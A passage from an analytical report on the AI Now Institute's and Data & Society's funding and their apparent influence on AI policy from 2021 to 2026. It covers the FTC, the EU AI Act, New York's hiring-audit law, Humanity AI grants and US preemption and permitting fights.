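A downloaded model still needs chips to run. A hospital might manage with its own machines, but a service with millions of users usually has to rent a data centre, often from the same cloud companies. DeepSeek itself trained on Nvidia chips. Falling prices can even increase total demand for computing, because people find more uses for it. Anthropic's rise is also mixed evidence, because it reached the front rank as a new company, but with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, which also supply its computing.

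AI Now's claim is therefore stronger for chips and cloud services than for models. That favours remedies such as fair access to cloud services over breaking up model developers, which now face more competition than the 2023 reports anticipated.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the EU AI Act

AI Now's leaders had a chance to argue this case inside government. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, under Lina Khan, appointed Whittaker, Kak and West as advisers on AI. The appointments are fairly strong evidence of access, but the direct grants could not have led to them because the grants began in 2023. Khan was already known for her work on the market power of technology companies, so she may have chosen advisers who agreed with her.

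In January 2024 the Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. Its staff report a year later described deals that required AI developers to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that these partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch providers and for rivals to get computing power and talent.

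These concerns closely match AI Now's. But the three advisers had left by the time the inquiry opened, and competition lawyers elsewhere were asking the same questions about Microsoft and OpenAI. AI Now may well have helped to put the subject on the Commission's agenda, but showing this would require an internal memo or an official's account. Omidyar Network bought its Anthropic shares about two months after the Commission sent Anthropic its order.

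The evidence is weaker in Europe. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified systems by their intended use, which left a gap for general-purpose models, since a single model can write advertisements or sort job applications. In April 2023 AI Now published a brief, signed by more than 50 experts and organisations, urging the EU to cover these models. AI Now argued that the original developer should be responsible for risks that a company building on the model could not see or fix.

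The final Act, which EU institutions agreed on in December 2023, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable models. But the EU's member governments had already backed some coverage of general-purpose AI in December 2022, four months before the brief, so AI Now did not introduce the idea. AI Now may have strengthened support for it or helped resist late efforts to weaken it.

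### New York City's hiring-audit law

*Confronting Tech Power* also warned against relying on audits as the main answer to harmful AI. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, provided a test of that approach. It requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software.

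*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined what employers did in the first months. Two of its authors, Briana Vecchione and Jacob Metcalf, worked at Data & Society, and others came from Cornell University and Consumer Reports. Data & Society had a grant from Omidyar Network at the time, but nothing links the study to that grant.

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched employers' websites and job listings as if they were applying for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 267 of the employers had openings in the city at the time, but the rates for this group were similar, with 14 audits and 12 notices. Most of the employers in the sample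 hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

An employer that posts no notice may still be following the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same program to score applicants, one that gives the score more weight than the interview must publish an audit, while one that weighs them equally need not. Outsiders cannot tell which is which. An employer might also use no such software, or might have sent its notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", because the public cannot count the employers that fail to comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

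The published audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* fell below 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, but employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. Some auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

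Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city relied on complaints to find violations, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one potential breach among 32 companies, whereas the state's auditors found 17.

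The Comptroller's office noted in a summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The students had met a similar problem, so the summary supports the study's diagnosis, but it does not show that the study prompted the state's review.

The department promised improvements, and its general approach has since become more aggressive under Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). More inspections could uncover employers that wrongly claim to be exempt, but the city would have to change its definition to cover those that are exempt because of how they weigh a score.

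## 2025 and 2026: pooled funding and disputes over AI law

### Humanity AI and its two kinds of grant

In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative to give people outside the technology industry more say over AI. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair it, and the Ford Foundation is also a member. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) lists five funding areas: democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security.

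Each member chooses its own "aligned" grants and pays for them from its own budget. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that administers money for other donors, manages a separate pooled fund. The launch announcement did not include a breakdown of the $500 million between aligned grants and the pooled fund.

The first pooled grants came in May 2026. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) includes $10 million for a future open call in the total, so the grants themselves came to $8 million. AI Now and nine other organisations received $500,000 each. The remaining $3 million was for AI Civics, a programme that Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. Both institutes also received money from individual members around this time:

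| Recipient | Amount | Who made the grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | $500,000 | Humanity AI's pooled fund | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government |
| Data & Society, with the Digital Public Library of America | $3 million | Humanity AI's pooled fund | AI Civics |
| AI Now | $2 million | MacArthur Foundation | Work on national security and AI |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | MacArthur Foundation | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
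| AI Now | $367,500 | Ford Foundation | General support, November 2025 to October 2026 |

The MacArthur Foundation describes its two grants as aligned with Humanity AI, a label the Ford Foundation doesn't use for its own. AI Now's three grants total about $2.87 million, more than six times the $450,000 in direct Omidyar Network grants from 2023 and 2024.

None of this counts as an Omidyar Network grant. MacArthur and Ford chose and paid their own recipients, and Omidyar Network's role as co-chair gives it no share in those decisions. Omidyar Network is partly responsible for the pooled grants, but the announcements do not state how much each member contributed. If all ten members had paid equally, its share of AI Now's $500,000 would be $50,000, and the decision would still have been a joint one. Omidyar Network Fund's tax return would probably list a payment into the pool as a grant to Rockefeller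 Philanthropy Advisors, so adding that payment to the grants the pool made would count some of the money twice.

Some aligned grants may not be additional money, either. MacArthur was funding Data & Society more than ten years before Humanity AI existed, and it might have renewed its support anyway. The founders promised "new investments", but outsiders can't tell what each would have spent without the initiative.

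It is unclear whether Omidyar Network made any new direct grants to the two institutes in 2025 or 2026. Data & Society lists it as a funder for 2024 to 2026, but the $300,000 payment in 2024 could explain that entry. The list on Omidyar Network's website stops in March 2024. The foundation's tax return for 2025 should show whether it made any such grants that year.

Humanity AI planned to launch its $10 million open call in the summer of 2026 and does not appear to have announced any winners by early December. The call could change who gets funded, because Omidyar Network does not accept unsolicited requests for its own grants.

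Unlike most of Data & Society's earlier work, AI Civics is mainly a programme of public discussion. It focuses on how communities can have a voice in the creation and use of AI, and its first phase will bring people together in libraries across the country, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Residents of a town considering a data centre, for example, might use such a meeting to work out what to ask the developer. These meetings could be valuable, but their effect on policy will be harder to trace than a report's, since residents who speak at a council meeting don't usually cite the event that prepared them.

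### "Artificial Power"

AI Now published its main report of the period, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), in June 2025, before Humanity AI began. The institute had argued in its 2023 reports that a few companies control the chips, cloud services and data needed to build AI. *Artificial Power* extends the argument from markets to institutions that use AI, such as welfare offices, hospitals and employers.

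The central claim of AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* is that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". A manager can choose scheduling software, but a warehouse worker whose shifts it sets usually cannot refuse it or see how it works. The report says that whoever deploys a system gains power over the people subject to it whether or not the technology works well, so better software would not remove the problem. An accurate scheduling system might even give the manager more control than a faulty one.

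The second new element is an argument about who bears the risk of the AI boom. Brennan, Kak and Myers West call the boom a bubble but think the largest companies could profit even if it bursts. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which spends most of it renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company's stake becomes valuable if the developer succeeds, but even if the developer fails, the cloud company has already earned the rent and still owns the data centre. Meanwhile, the public may have paid for tax breaks or new power lines.

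This is a useful account of the incentives, but it understates the companies' risk. The chips in a data centre lose value quickly, and a collapse in demand would leave their owner with expensive equipment that few customers wanted. An investor also gains little when a developer pays it rent with the investor's own money.

The report's evidence comes mostly from earlier journalism and research, and its quality varies. The cases of automated systems harming people are the strongest part, because others can check the events they describe. One case involves MyCity, a service that New York City put millions of dollars into. In 2024, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that MyCity's chatbot had told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

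The summary's evidence on the technology and its finances is out of date. It cites the abstract of a 2018 paper on machine translation to show that false statements by language models are an "intractable" problem. It also says that no profitable uses of AI existed or were in prospect, and points to large losses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim about profitability was wrong. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, although it lost $567 million in the third, as Fortune reported that November. A bubble is still possible, because a company can earn large revenues and be worth much less than investors have paid.

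*Artificial Power* also says the main companies in the market had hardly changed since 2023. Its list of six includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all much younger than Microsoft, Google and Meta. The claim is more accurate for the companies that supply money and computing, as in the 2023 reports.

Brennan and colleagues wrote *Artificial Power* for community organisers as well as officials, and wanted it to move "from diagnosis to action". AI Now followed this plan in its later work. In December 2025 it hosted a panel on using policy to stop data centre expansion, and in September 2026 it advertised for a researcher in local policy and land use.

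### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a provision in their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the provision, said it defined AI very broadly and included automated decision-making systems. The ban also covered local governments, so it could have stopped New York City from enforcing its law requiring audits of automated hiring tools.

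Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, testified against the ban before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that month. The House passed the bill on 22 May with the ban still in it. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, which every state receives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the bill became law without it.

AI Now got the result it wanted, but the only evidence of its influence is its testimony, and the chamber that heard it voted for the ban. Many others opposed the ban, including unions, civil rights groups and state attorneys general from both parties. Truthout's *Dangerous Giveaway to Big Tech CEOs Included in GOP’s Draft Budget Bill* reported that Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, had announced a joint letter and called the provision a gift to technology executives. Republican governors also wanted to keep their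 states' laws, and they probably had more influence on Republican senators than AI Now did. The vote was 99 to 1, so it is very unlikely that any single research group decided the outcome.

Republicans tried again to block state AI laws late in 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, reports in its newsletter *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* objections from Republican governors in Texas, Florida and Arkansas.

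### The People's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan called for faster permits for data centres and for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. AI Now had announced the People's AI Action Plan the day before as a "counter-weight" to the White House plan, which it said industry had backed.

The People's AI Action Plan had no visible effect on federal policy. The administration kept to its own programme, as the executive order on state AI laws shows. The plan may have helped its supporters agree on a common position, but only evidence from the other groups could show that it changed what they did.

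### A national rule in place of state laws

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the next proposal to limit state laws, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

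There is a serious case for a single national rule. If each state requires a different safety test, a ten-person company that trains a model to tutor children and sells it nationwide may need more lawyers than engineers. Google could easily absorb the same cost, so state rules could strengthen the large companies whose power AI Now wants to reduce. Because a model is the same product everywhere, the strictest large state can also end up setting the rule for people who have no vote there. Supporters of lighter regulation add that delay makes people wait longer for useful products and may let foreign competitors catch up.

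On 18 June, AI Now joined more than 130 groups in a letter against the draft. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) accepts that parts of the draft, including its transparency rules, were worthwhile, but argues that Congress could pass them without restricting the states. The groups wanted a federal "floor" on which states could build, according to the copy published by Check My Ads, one of the campaigns involved. Data & Society signed a separate 2026 letter on workers and AI, published by the Economic Policy Institute. Its signatories also asked for a floor and warned that a fixed federal framework would soon be out of date.

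A federal floor would protect people in states that have passed no AI laws, but it doesn't solve the tutoring company's problem, since each state could still add its own requirements. The main disagreement is over whether Congress would write strong rules and keep them current. One national rule has clear advantages if Congress would do that, but otherwise blocking state laws removes protections and puts little in their place. The 2025 ban has this flaw because it came with no federal rules. The 2026 draft was more defensible because it would have replaced some state rules with federal duties.

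The campaign against the draft also overstated its reach. Demand Progress said in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) that the draft would have prevented states from regulating AI. Law360 described it more narrowly. A state law requiring developers to test models before release would have been at risk, but a law on how employers use hiring software would seem to have had a good chance of surviving. Much would have depended on how courts interpreted "development".

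The draft does not appear to have become law. By late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). AI Now's signature is weak evidence of influence because so many groups signed and Congress was already struggling to act on AI.

### Data centres and the permitting law

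AI Now's staff also testified in several other places. Alli Finn appeared before a Philadelphia city council committee in October 2025, and Aashna Agarwal testified in New York a year later. In June 2026 Katie Wells spoke to a House subcommittee on workforce protections. Myers West addressed the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on innovation, affordability and American dominance in AI (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, 2026). These appearances show that lawmakers wanted to hear from AI Now, but no decision has been tied to the testimony.

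Senators from both parties promoted the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Supporters of renewable energy had reasons to want it, since wind and solar farms also need permits and power lines. Lavelle (2026), in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*, reported that the bill would make AI companies pay their electric grid costs, but that opponents feared it would accelerate the data centre boom.

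On 13 November 2026, AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) urged Congress to reject the bill. It made three objections:

- The bill was a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry.
- It overrode some of the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over large technology companies.
- It gave electricity customers only token protection in exchange for a rapid expansion of data centres.

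The first objection follows from *Artificial Power*, which had warned that AI companies would seek government help to reduce their risks. But "bailout" is an exaggeration, because the word normally means public money for a failing business, and this bill mainly offered faster permits. Faster permits are valuable to a company with billions of dollars of chips it can't yet power, but they are also valuable to wind farm developers.

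The other two objections are stronger. Making a data centre's owner pay for any new power line it needs protects households from that cost, but does not reduce noise or water use. A town that can no longer refuse the project has also lost its best means of bargaining over these problems. How far the bill weakened local powers is disputed. In *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), Heatmap News judged the bill's data centre provisions "neither all good nor all bad".

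The Senate passed the bill on 19 November, six days after AI Now's statement. The House followed on 1 December by 249 votes to 176 (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). Trump signed it two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, Blum (2026) described the legislation as a major boost to the AI boom.

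AI Now lost, and there is no sign that it secured any changes to the text. Tribes, environmental organisations and community groups had also asked the sponsors for amendments. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative, said in *Jayapal Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Jayapal, 2026) that the Senate's version addressed none of their concerns. She also objected to what she called "forever permits" for data centres.

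Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) made a similar bailout argument in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, 12 days after AI Now's statement. They may have taken the idea from AI Now or reached it independently, but in either case a magazine article is not evidence that the argument influenced policy.

### The charge of partisan funding

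Conservative critics say that foundations like Omidyar Network pay for left-wing advocacy and call it research. The conservative Capital Research Center, in a profile on its website InfluenceWatch, accuses Data & Society of promoting censorship and concentrating on misinformation from the right. Its profile of the AI Now Institute repeats a charge from the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, that Omidyar-funded groups used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies.

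The Federal Trade Commission appointed three people from AI Now in 2021, and Omidyar Network's money had already reached the institute through the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The records don't show that Omidyar Network or its money secured the appointments.

The profiles also contain errors and omissions. InfluenceWatch dates AI Now's founding to 2007, ten years too early. It says 12 left-leaning foundations supported Data & Society in 2021, but it names only 11, plus the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. It omits Luminate, although Data & Society lists a Luminate grant for 2019 to 2021 that would have helped the critics' case.

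Omidyar Network's cooperation with the Biden White House is better evidence for them. Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a conservative news service, linked the $30 million for generative AI to an initiative that Vice President Kamala Harris had announced, as Omidyar Network itself had done. The White House said the ten foundations involved would advance priorities Harris had set out. That is unusually close cooperation between donors and an administration, though the Daily Caller article mentions neither AI Now nor Data & Society.

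Both institutes can answer the suggestion that donors control their work by pointing to their published commitments to independence. The critics could accept those commitments and still object that donors choose groups whose politics they share.

Much of AI Now's work can fairly be called "advocacy". *Artificial Power* attacks "tech oligarchs" and offers a strategy for defeating them, and AI Now told Congress how to vote in its permitting statement. US charities may take positions on bills within limits, but they may not support or oppose candidates. AI Now came close to electoral politics when it used the statement to praise voters for electing supporters of data centre moratoria, although the election was already over.

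"Partisan" fits less well, because both parties have members on each side of AI Now's disputes with the technology industry, its most consistent opponent. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the ban on state AI laws that AI Now opposed in 2025. The 2026 draft that it opposed had a Democratic co-author, and 46 House Democrats voted for the permitting bill while 11 Republicans voted against it. The pooled fund's recipients also include the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, and Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded.

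An institute's advocacy and research can also differ in reliability. A conservative who distrusts Data & Society can still repeat the search for hiring audits in *Null Compliance* and count the results. No similar check exists for the claim that voters "rejected" the AI buildout, because people choose candidates for many reasons.
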